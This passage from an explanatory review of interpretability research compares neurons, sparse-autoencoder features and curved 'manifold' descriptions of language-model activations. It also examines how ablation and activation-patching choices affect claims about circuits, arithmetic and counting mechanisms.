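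The experiment is therefore evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step, and this step does not seem to be an artifact of the transcoders. It doesn't establish that the neuron circuit is the better description. The two studies used different models, and both found the same steps, one using neurons and the other using transcoder features.

### How many jobs does a neuron have?

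Cammarata makes a much stronger claim than Arora and colleagues, arguing that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and that a network's own neurons are its "legible building blocks". In 2019, Cammarata helped find one of the original examples of superposition, an image model that seemed to spread a car feature over several dog neurons. Cammarata's essay now argues that nothing later in the model uses that combination, so the model was not storing the car there.

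As an alternative, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An analyst who saw the neuron only after training might think it responded to two unrelated patterns.

A neuron's activation in a modern language model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these two poles separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

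The essay also cautions against taking these percentages too literally, because they depend on how many weak activations the analyst includes and on what counts as one concept. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Suppose its activation reaches 10 on text about the Titanic, 3 on other voyages and 1 on steam engines. An analyst who ignores values below 5 will find one concept, while an analyst who includes everything above 0.5 will find three, or only one if "historic sea travel" counts as a single concept.

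Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the success of its methods. In November 2026, Goodfire tried to justify ignoring weak activations in a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The study used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word).

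When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero on every token, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the weak activations barely affect the loss, a description of only the strong ones still captures most of what a neuron does.

However, a small percentage increase in loss can be equivalent to losing a lot of training. For the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, an increase of about 8% was equivalent to losing most of its training. The comparison is rough because the models are so different, but it suggests that the discarded activations could still matter for rarer abilities.

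Tigges and colleagues then traced what activates each neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. This method tests whether the network uses a neuron in the same way each time, rather than whether the neuron's inputs look alike to a person. That is a better criterion for a mechanistic explanation, although the analyst still decides how similar two patterns must be to count as one mode. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

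### Testing the descriptions

AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways:

- **Detection.** A language model used the description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was 95% accurate at telling such passages from random text.
- **Simulation.** A language model predicted the neuron's activation on each token. Using the predictions in place of the ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that the researchers considered repairable.
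- **Input synthesis.** The descriptions made it possible to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is fairly easy to pass. The description "ships" would score well for a neuron that responds only to the Titanic, because random text rarely mentions ships. Heap and colleagues also found, using SAEs, that language models can write high-scoring descriptions for networks with random weights. Simulation is more demanding because it requires the right values on particular tokens, but it was tested only on strong activations. Input synthesis is the most impressive result, since a description that only summarised old examples would be unlikely to produce a new record activation.

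None of these scores alone shows that neurons are better than other directions, because an arbitrary direction in activation space might also have few modes and a good description. The study's analysis of modes therefore includes random directions as baselines, and the case for neurons depends on how far they outperform them.

For sparsity, at least, we can estimate how a random basis would perform. After a random rotation, the coordinates of an activation vector would roughly follow a bell curve, and the largest 7.8% would hold only about 38% of the vector's squared length. Zeroing the others would remove most of that length and probably raise the loss by much more than 2.9%. The result is therefore good evidence that neurons are sparser than random axes, though it doesn't compare them with axes trained to be sparse.

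### Does the sparsity hold in other models?

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needed to keep its loss within 2.9% of the original. In the four families of ordinary models, without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed for each token rose in every family:

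| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's figure also excludes the model's shared expert, which runs on every token. Tigges and colleagues left this expert untouched. Including its neurons raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. If we rank all the active neurons together, 12% are enough to keep the loss within the same limit.

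The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

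These results show that neurons with clear roles would not be enough to make an explanation readable, because a model could use 286,000 of them for one token. This is compatible with the claim that most neurons have one main job. Arora and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale, and list the number of neurons in a circuit as a limitation of their method.

### Meanings that change with the text

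A neuron's apparent meaning also depends on which texts the analyst looks at. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) reports an example from BERT, an earlier language model. In one dataset, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 suggested that it encoded song titles, or perhaps the grammatical structure those sentences shared. In other datasets, it seemed to encode something else. An analyst with only one dataset would have reported a simple concept, with plenty of examples to support it.

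The illusion also occurred with linear combinations of neurons. SAE directions are such combinations, so learned features do not automatically avoid the problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish directions that represent a concept across datasets from those that represent it only within one, and recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

A large corpus reduces this risk for the Goodfire study but doesn't remove it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the study, asks for tests on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. People most need to predict a model's behaviour in these cases, and a description based on ordinary text might fail there.

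### Judging neurons by what they write

Another way to interpret a neuron is to look at its effect on the residual stream instead of at what activates it. A neuron adds its activation multiplied by a fixed vector, its column of the down-projection, so its contribution can change in size and sign between inputs but always lies along the same line.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) used this approach in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project for the Anthropic Fellows Program. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found a neuron that is active both on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about the author of a Gospel. The answers are "John the Ripper" and "John", and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automatic description of the inputs that activate the neuron did not mention John.

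A neuron could still add two unrelated concepts at once, because its fixed vector might be a mixture of directions, such as one for "cat" and one for "car". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons did this in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

This is a lower standard than the one neurons failed to meet in 2023. The "John" neuron still responds to unrelated topics, so its activation is still an ambiguous sign of what the input contains. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but they measure different things.

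Reading a neuron's output also requires a second vocabulary. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates a direction inside the model into the words it promotes. The lens averages gradients from many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average, and they built a version of the lens that mostly discards those positions. Even a perfect lens of this kind might miss a concept that has no convenient word, so some neurons that seem to write one concept may also write others.

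Facts were still spread across neurons under this approach. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. A single neuron may therefore be interpretable without encoding a whole fact.

### Do neurons work as well in practice?

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful without further training. They selected neurons by their descriptions and outputs, then used them to detect harmful text and to steer models. As detectors, the neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

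*Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering, contrary to some earlier comparisons. Success at steering is a practical reason to use SAE features, but it isn't strong evidence that the network uses them, because any direction that overlaps enough with the one the network uses can push its output towards the desired answer.

### What people recognise in images

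Most of these studies relied on AI models or the researchers themselves to judge what neurons mean. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) instead collected 16,835 responses from 481 people. They compared neurons with learned dictionaries in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16.

In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or dictionary direction, along with nine contrasting images. The participant then chose which of two new images matched the first set. This should be easier when the images in the first set share an obvious pattern than when they mix, for example, cats with cars. Each participant saw images for either neurons or dictionary directions, but not both.

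People did consistently better with the dictionaries, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. The dictionaries came from non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds activations by adding directions with no negative entries, so the result may not hold for SAEs. The task also measures whether the strongest examples look alike, not whether the network uses them in the same way. The "John" neuron would probably score badly on a text version of this task, even though its effect is consistent.

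ResNet50 was the more interpretable of the two networks, but this was clear only with dictionaries. Colin and colleagues measured how closely the dictionary directions lined up with neurons, on a scale from 0 for a direction spread evenly over all neurons, like u, to 1 for a single neuron. ResNet50's directions scored lower than the other network's. An analyst who tested only neurons would have underestimated ResNet50's interpretability because its patterns were spread over more neurons.

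Principal components, like dictionaries, have outperformed neurons. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an older image classifier. The most important components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons, and people found them easier to interpret. So when a dictionary outperforms neurons, that may only mean neurons were a poor choice for that network.

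Cammarata's experiments suggest that the network's design is part of the reason. In the original version of InceptionV1, another image classifier, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% were. These figures are Cammarata's own assessment, so they aren't directly comparable with the choices of the 481 participants in Colin and colleagues' study. But both results could be right, because Colin and colleagues tested standard versions of older networks. Whether neurons are a good unit may therefore depend on the network, in which case researchers have to test each one.

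The answer may differ between parts of one network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects language models to compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, where there is more need to save space, but not among MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. One of Linsefors's arguments is that Bushnaq and colleagues found fewer active pieces in the MLP weights than there were neurons. This suggests that the neurons have enough room for the pieces, but not that each piece has its own neuron. For example, u and v fit in the two-neuron layer, but neither is a neuron.

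## Is a curved representation better described by directions or by its shape?

Neurons and dictionary latents each correspond to a single direction, so researchers who disagree about which to use still agree that a feature lies along a line. In 2022, a network trained on the board game Othello seemed to be an exception, until other researchers looked for different variables in it.

### An Othello board in two sets of labels

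Othello-GPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters that learned to predict legal Othello moves from lists of earlier moves alone. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested whether it also represents the board. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's activations as input, to predict whether each of the 64 squares was empty or held a black or white disc. Nonlinear probes were much more accurate than linear ones, which suggested that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

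A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and other colleagues replaced the colour labels with "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's. Linear probes could read these labels, and when the researchers edited the network's representation of a square, its predictions of legal moves changed. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the network has to play both sides in turn, so these labels suit it better than colours do.

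The labels matter because converting between a disc's colour and whether it is "mine" depends on whose turn it is. Let s be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Then m = s·t is 1 when the disc is "mine", meaning it belongs to the player about to move, and −1 otherwise. The colour is s = m·t.

| m (mine = 1) | t (Black to move = 1) | Colour |
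|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Black |
| −1 | −1 | Black |
| 1 | −1 | White |
| −1 | 1 | White |

If we plot m against t, the two black cases are at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the white ones. A network that stores m and t along two directions will therefore pass a linear test for "mine" and fail one for "black". The network was the same in both tests, and the apparent nonlinearity came from the analysts' choice of variable.

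### Covering a curve with directions

Some representations stay curved even with better labels. If the months were placed in order along a straight line, December and January would be at opposite ends, even though they are neighbours. On a circle, with month n at (cos 30°n, sin 30°n), every month is next to its neighbours. The circle takes two dimensions, although a single number, the angle, specifies the month.

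An SAE can reconstruct this circle from four latents that point right, left, up and down. The sparsity penalty is then λ for a point on one of these axes and 1.41λ for a point midway between two. With twelve latents, one for each month, the penalty is at most 1.04λ anywhere on the circle. An SAE can therefore reduce its penalty by covering a curve with many local latents.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes between global and local ways of capturing a manifold. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* found both in artificial data containing spheres, doughnuts and other shapes, depending on how many directions the sparse autoencoder (SAE) used for each reconstruction. SAEs trained on real networks fell between the two. In one example, a latent for cold weather covered one end of a temperature curve and a latent for extreme heat covered the other. Goodfire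 also found several curves and surfaces in Llama 3.1 8B by grouping latents by their patterns of activity and examining the space each group spanned.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison of the two descriptions in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published online in October 2025. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum" with its full stop, needs ten more, so the model should start a new line. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out the character count.

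The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. A linear probe can still predict the count almost perfectly after the first layers (R² = 0.985), because it needs only one direction along which the activations rise steadily with the count. It ignores how they bend in the other directions, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model has a single "count" direction.

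Gurnee and colleagues also trained a dictionary with 10 million features, ten of which follow the character count. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. For most counts, two of these features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. Reconstructing the activations from the ten features gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature.

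The curve is useful because the model has to compare the count i with the line width k. An attention score multiplies a query by a key. If each number had only one dimension, the score would be proportional to i × k and would keep growing as the line got longer, with no peak near the limit. On a circle, where θ_n is the angle for the number n, a head can rotate one number by a fixed angle δ before comparing them:

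score = cos(θ_k − θ_i − δ)

This peaks when the count is a fixed distance below the width. The model's real curve is more complicated, but some attention heads do something similar. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one of these heads applies its query and key matrices, the similarity is close to 1 for counts just below the width. One such head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, so the model adds up the outputs of several heads with different offsets.

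The model's last layers represent the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can therefore separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

Removing the count's subspace from an early layer did substantial damage only where a line break came next. In the "aluminum" example, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, and doing this in six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. They also found that some counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the example disrupted the line break, but with most of the 180 two-character strings they tried, a line break remained the top prediction.

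These interventions show that the model uses the count, but they cannot decide between the ten features and the curve, which occupy the same subspace. Gurnee and colleagues consider the two descriptions equivalent apart from reconstruction error, so they are translations rather than rivals. Each has costs:

- **Features** made the discovery possible. An earlier attempt with probes and patching failed because the researchers did not know which quantities to look for. But features break one curve into many pieces and interactions, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax".
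- **The curve** made the rotation in the attention heads easy to see, and after finding one such head, the researchers correctly predicted that there would be more. But it took a lot of their time, and the method works best for quantities that they can already name and measure. For the meaning of the next word, they used only features.

### Three accounts of addition

For addition in language models, it is less clear whether the descriptions are translations. Kantamneni and Tegmark model each number a from 0 to 99 as a point on a generalised helix:

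helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

C is a matrix fitted to the activations. The list has one term that grows with the number and two for each period T, nine in total. In GPT-J, patching in the real activations for a number raised the right answer's score by 8.34. The fitted helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal relevance, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model rotates the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b, as in the clock procedure. They could not isolate the step that does this, so the model might instead use something like the pizza procedure.

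In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe a "bag of heuristics" in which each neuron follows a simple rule, such as raising the scores of answers from 150 to 180 when the result of a subtraction is in that range. They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule. When they removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covered fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on other problems.

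In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced features through Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path produced an approximate sum, near 92. A parallel path used a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". This feature works like an entry in a lookup table and activates "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two paths gave 95. The same lookup feature was active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation. Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

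| | Helix | Heuristics | Lookup features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Vocabulary | Waves and a line | Rules for single neurons | Learned features |
| Main causal test | Patch in a fitted helix | Remove the neurons for a rule | Swap one feature for another |
| Share explained | 86% of the effect of patching the real activations (GPT-J) | Circuit faithfulness of 0.96 | Traced on individual prompts |

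The scores in the last row are not comparable. Nikankin and colleagues calculated the 0.96 for a circuit of whole attention heads and MLPs, before sorting any neurons into rules. That score shows that they found the right parts of the model, but not that those parts use heuristics.

### Which of these accounts can all be true?

Many of the three accounts' claims about representation are compatible. Whether a sum ends in 5 depends only on its remainder after division by 10, and any such rule can be written as a combination of waves whose periods are 10 divided by a whole number. A rule for sums in a certain range corresponds to waves with longer periods and the linear term. Haiku has a similar split, with one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size. GPT-J could therefore contain both the helix and the heuristics that the two teams reported in it. Nikankin and colleagues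 agree that models use waves but call this a partial view.

The accounts conflict over how the parts work together. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe one algorithm that treats every pair of numbers alike, while Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules and conclude that the models use no robust algorithm. Removing the neurons for a rule does not settle this, because even if a group of neurons together formed a wave, a neuron that peaked on sums ending in 5 would contribute most to those sums, and removing it would mainly damage them.

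The models' mistakes aren't clear evidence for heuristics either. Nikankin and colleagues expected problems with wrong answers to have fewer relevant rules. On average they had more, but the rules' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker. *The Shape of Addition* instead attributes errors to noise in a continuous representation, which can push a sum across the boundary between two digits. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites a finding that arithmetic accuracy depends on how closely the output representation follows sine waves. There would be no particular reason to expect this if the models used a collection of unrelated rules.

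### Adding months in base ten

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) compares representation and computation within one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model represents the months on a circle, so it could find the month six months after August by moving six steps around that circle, or it could add 8 and 6 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February. Both procedures give the right answer, but they differ in what the model represents along the way. On a twelve-month circle, 9 and 21 are the same point, September, while in ordinary addition they remain different numbers.

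Feucht and colleagues first searched for a subspace whose contents they could swap between two runs to change the answer as expected. The MLP in layer 18 combined the month and the number of steps. When they patched the result from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model output the sum, such as 14, in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct. It never output a month, and it distinguished 9 from 21. Patching the result of 6 + 8 into a month question made the model answer "February". This evidence supports ordinary addition over the rival account.

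Only 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, perform most of this computation. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, each active neuron outputs a vector, and the angle of the combined vector gives the sum's remainder when divided by that period. For 18 + 4, the combined vector from the period-5 neurons points to 2, because 22 is 2 more than a multiple of 5.

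Some of these neurons look like heuristics when examined one at a time. One responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. Another responds when both numbers are even. The rules and the waves therefore describe the same neurons, but only the waves explain how the neurons combine, so the geometric account is better for this step in this model.

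Feucht and colleagues could change the model's answers with the waves alone only by making them ten times as strong as normal, which suggests that later layers also use other information. They did not study how the model turns 14 back into February, and their results may not apply to GPT-J or Haiku.

### Do researchers find circles because they look for them?

Engels, Michaud and colleagues found the month circle in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* by clustering an SAE's directions and plotting the activations that each cluster rebuilt. Moving an activation along the circle changed the model's answer predictably. Given Feucht and colleagues' results, this is better read as evidence that the model uses the circle to identify the starting month. It had previously seemed like evidence that the model does modular addition by moving around the circle.

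Critics worry more broadly about what they call the streetlight effect. Researchers already knew about circles in small networks trained on modular addition, so they were primed to notice more of them. One commenter on *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* quoted a description of the search, which involved thousands of panels of plots, most not obviously interesting. The commenter asked whether viewing two-dimensional slices of a space with up to five dimensions favours shapes that people recognise.

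The usual reply is that cyclic tasks leave few alternatives to circles. Shifts around a cycle single out waves, as in modular addition, and most waves come in pairs that form circles, so circles would appear even if no one were looking for them. The post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* adds that the order of the days and months is more striking than their closeness. Ignoring rotations and reflections, seven days can go around a circle in 360 different orders, and twelve months in almost 20 million. An analyst too eager to see circles would be very unlikely to find the months in the right order by chance.

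This reply makes the circles more likely to be real, but weaker evidence about the model's computation. If the similarity between two months depends only on how far apart they are, their principal components will be waves, whatever the model does with them. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou et al., 2026) cites work that found the same circles in word2vec and traced them to patterns in the text. Word2vec learns only from which words appear near each other.

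Fu and colleagues found that waves in the representation of numbers are even less informative. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out in every language model they examined, and also in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a stronger period-10 wave than a transformer trained on the same text. But a linear probe could read a number's last digit well from the transformer and not at all from the LSTM.

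Suppose a network represents each number from 0 to 99 by a single value, r + Bm, where r is the last digit and m is the tens digit. If B is 0, the value is the last digit, so all numbers ending in 4 have the value 4. If B is 1, the numbers 4, 13, 22, 31 and 40 all have the value 4, so the value no longer determines the last digit. The period-10 wave is equally strong in both cases because it depends on the differences between the average values for each last digit, which B does not change.

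Fu and colleagues therefore consider it unreliable to infer modular structure from a spectrum, and cite Nanda and colleagues' study of grokking as an example of this inference. Their criticism applies only to the spectral evidence, since Nanda and colleagues also removed the frequencies and measured the effect on performance.

### Steering along a curve

Another way to compare the descriptions is to steer a model, which means changing its activations to push its output towards a chosen answer. On a weekday circle, the midpoint of a straight path from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 of a radius from the centre and at least 0.8 of a radius from every day. A path around the circle goes through Tuesday and Wednesday instead.

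*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports this kind of difference in a language model that predicts numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. Steering in a straight line from an average of 300 towards 700 made the predictions too widely spread by the time the average reached 500. Steering along the curve moved the average and kept the spread about right. In a similar experiment on weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B, Goodfire also found that steering along the curve gave cleaner changes than steering in a straight line.

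These results count against describing a curved quantity with one direction, but not against describing it with a dictionary. A researcher can follow the curve with a group of local latents by turning one down while turning up the next. Midway between two neighbouring months, the straight path is still 0.97 of a radius from the centre, so steering with twelve latents would be almost the same as steering around the circle.

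## What can ablation and causal tests settle?

Steering a model around a curve and steering it through a row of local latents can give almost the same result, so that experiment does not distinguish between the two descriptions. Other interventions have been more decisive, such as removing the key frequencies from a network that does addition modulo 113. How much an intervention can settle depends on what the researcher replaces the original activations with and on what counts as a match between the network and the explanation.

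### Three ways to remove a component

Besides zero ablation and mean ablation, researchers use resampling ablation, which patches in the component's value from another input, chosen at random.

Suppose a network adds two components, a and b, and answers "yes" whenever the total is above 3.5. A question whose answer is yes gives a = 2 and b = 3, and a question whose answer is no gives a = 0 and b = 1. An analyst proposes that a alone is the circuit and tests this by ablating b.

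| Ablation of b | Total, yes question | Total, no question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | 100% |
| Zero | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Mean (b = 2) | 4 | 2 | 100% |
| Resampling (b = 3 or 1) | 5 or 3 | 3 or 1 | 75% |

The same circuit does no better than chance in one test and is perfect in another. Mean ablation removes only the information that b carries about the answer. Zero ablation also removes b's average level, which the threshold of 3.5 depends on. Resampling has the advantage of using only values that b actually takes, but it can supply information about the wrong input, and it can create a combination, such as a = 2 with b = 1, that no input produces.

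Resampling also requires a choice of replacement inputs. In a much-studied task, a language model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, point out that different attention heads can appear necessary depending on whether the replacement sentence swaps the names or has different wording. Miller and colleagues, among others, had already shown in 2024 that such choices change faithfulness scores.

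### Eight heads in common, or none

In a study published in July 2026, Sheng and Fu kept the task and the models fixed and varied how they extracted and compared circuits. Their models had eight layers with 128 attention heads each, and learned to choose the next step in short logic proofs, such as proving "p and q" from separate proofs of p and q. One model was ordinary, and the other had 75% of its weights fixed at zero.

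To see whether the two models shared a circuit, Sheng and Fu listed the ten most connected heads in each model's circuit. They divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.666, which corresponds to eight shared heads out of ten. But many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by head number, so it tended to pick the same heads from both models. When they broke ties at random, using the same circuits and scores, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about one shared head in every two comparisons.

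Other comparisons also showed little in common. The overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for random draws weighted by score. A separate method, which scored individual weights and produced no ties at the cut-off, gave a head overlap of 0.006, about what would be expected by chance.

This does not prove that the models use different mechanisms. The extraction selects a set of components sufficient to preserve the answer, and a model may contain several such sets. Even in two extractions from the same model, the groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, compared with 0.75 to 0.77 for random sets of the same size in the sparse model.

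Sheng and Fu ranked models that had started reinforcement learning from different checkpoints by circuit size, and the ranking stayed the same when they repeated or varied the extraction. They also ablated the components that appeared in a circuit for combined proofs but in none of the circuits for the separate steps. In the sparse model, this reduced accuracy on combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the separate steps stayed above 99%. This is direct evidence that combined proofs depend on those components, although ablating smaller matched subsets gave less consistent results.

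### Patching a direction that seems to do nothing

Patching has a further problem when it targets a direction instead of a whole component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a network that takes in a number x, computes three hidden activations, and returns x:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is always zero, so x seems to travel through h₃.

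Now patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the two activations that seem to do nothing. The coordinate along v is x/√2 for the original input and x′/√2 for another input x′. Replacing the first with the second adds (x′ − x)/√2 times v:

patched h = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

output = 2(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′

For example, with x = 1 and x′ = 5, h changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output changes from 1 to 5. We would see the same result if v carried the number.

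Makelov and colleagues call h₁ disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ dormant, because it could affect the output but never varies. The patch works because v combines the two. It takes the difference between the inputs from h₁ and writes part of it into h₂, which changes the output. In the example, h₂ becomes 2, although it is 0 on every real input.

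Ablating v doesn't expose the problem. If we set the coordinate along v to zero, h becomes (x/2, −x/2, x) and the output falls to 0. If we keep that coordinate and zero everything perpendicular to it, h becomes (x/2, x/2, 0) and the output is x again. So v has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, which Arora and colleagues would call a perfect circuit. The same is true of h₃. The problem shows up only when we ablate h₁ and h₂ together, which leaves the output at x.

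### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2 small, using the task with two names. In this task, the model has to track whether the right name came first or second. They searched for this information with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find the direction that, when patched, best changes the answer as intended. They ran DAS on the MLP in layer 8, which an earlier study had found to contribute almost nothing to this task, and on the residual stream just after that layer.

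The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. At 100%, the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

| Patch | Preference removed | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
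| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP's 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activations have no effect on anything later. Most of the MLP direction's effect vanished when its component in those dimensions was removed. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as disconnected if three heads known to use the name's position could not read it. Removing the disconnected component of the residual stream direction made little difference.

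Makelov and colleagues also gave the MLP random weights, trained a new direction on its activations, and added the effect of the patch to the real layer's output. This direction had an even larger effect than the original. The effect therefore seems to depend on where the layer sits in the network, not on what the layer has learned. They expect a similar direction in most MLP layers that lie between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

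Researchers can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome with a small change to one layer's weights. Earlier work found that such edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Dormant pathways may also explain this result, because Makelov and colleagues showed that the edits are closely related to patches along a single direction, which could work through such a pathway. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the model stores a fact.

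### Illusion or discovery?

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP direction an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They are a different group from the Wu and colleagues who studied permutation networks.

One of Wu and colleagues' objections is that h₃ would also count as an illusion. The output depends on h only along (0, 2, 1), so the direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched from 5 into 1 using only the remainder, the output rose to 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remained.

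This calculation depends on the length of the remainder, which is less than 1 and so weakens the patch. By the same method, 40% of the effect of v survives, which would make v look more genuine than h₃. Makelov and colleagues rescaled the remainder to length 1 in their code. With that rescaling, both patches move the output all the way to 5 and neither direction looks illusory, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make things worse for h₃. The objection still has force, because neither version of the test singles out v. The toy network has only one output, so removing the disconnected part of any useful direction leaves the same line. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the layer has 768 outputs.

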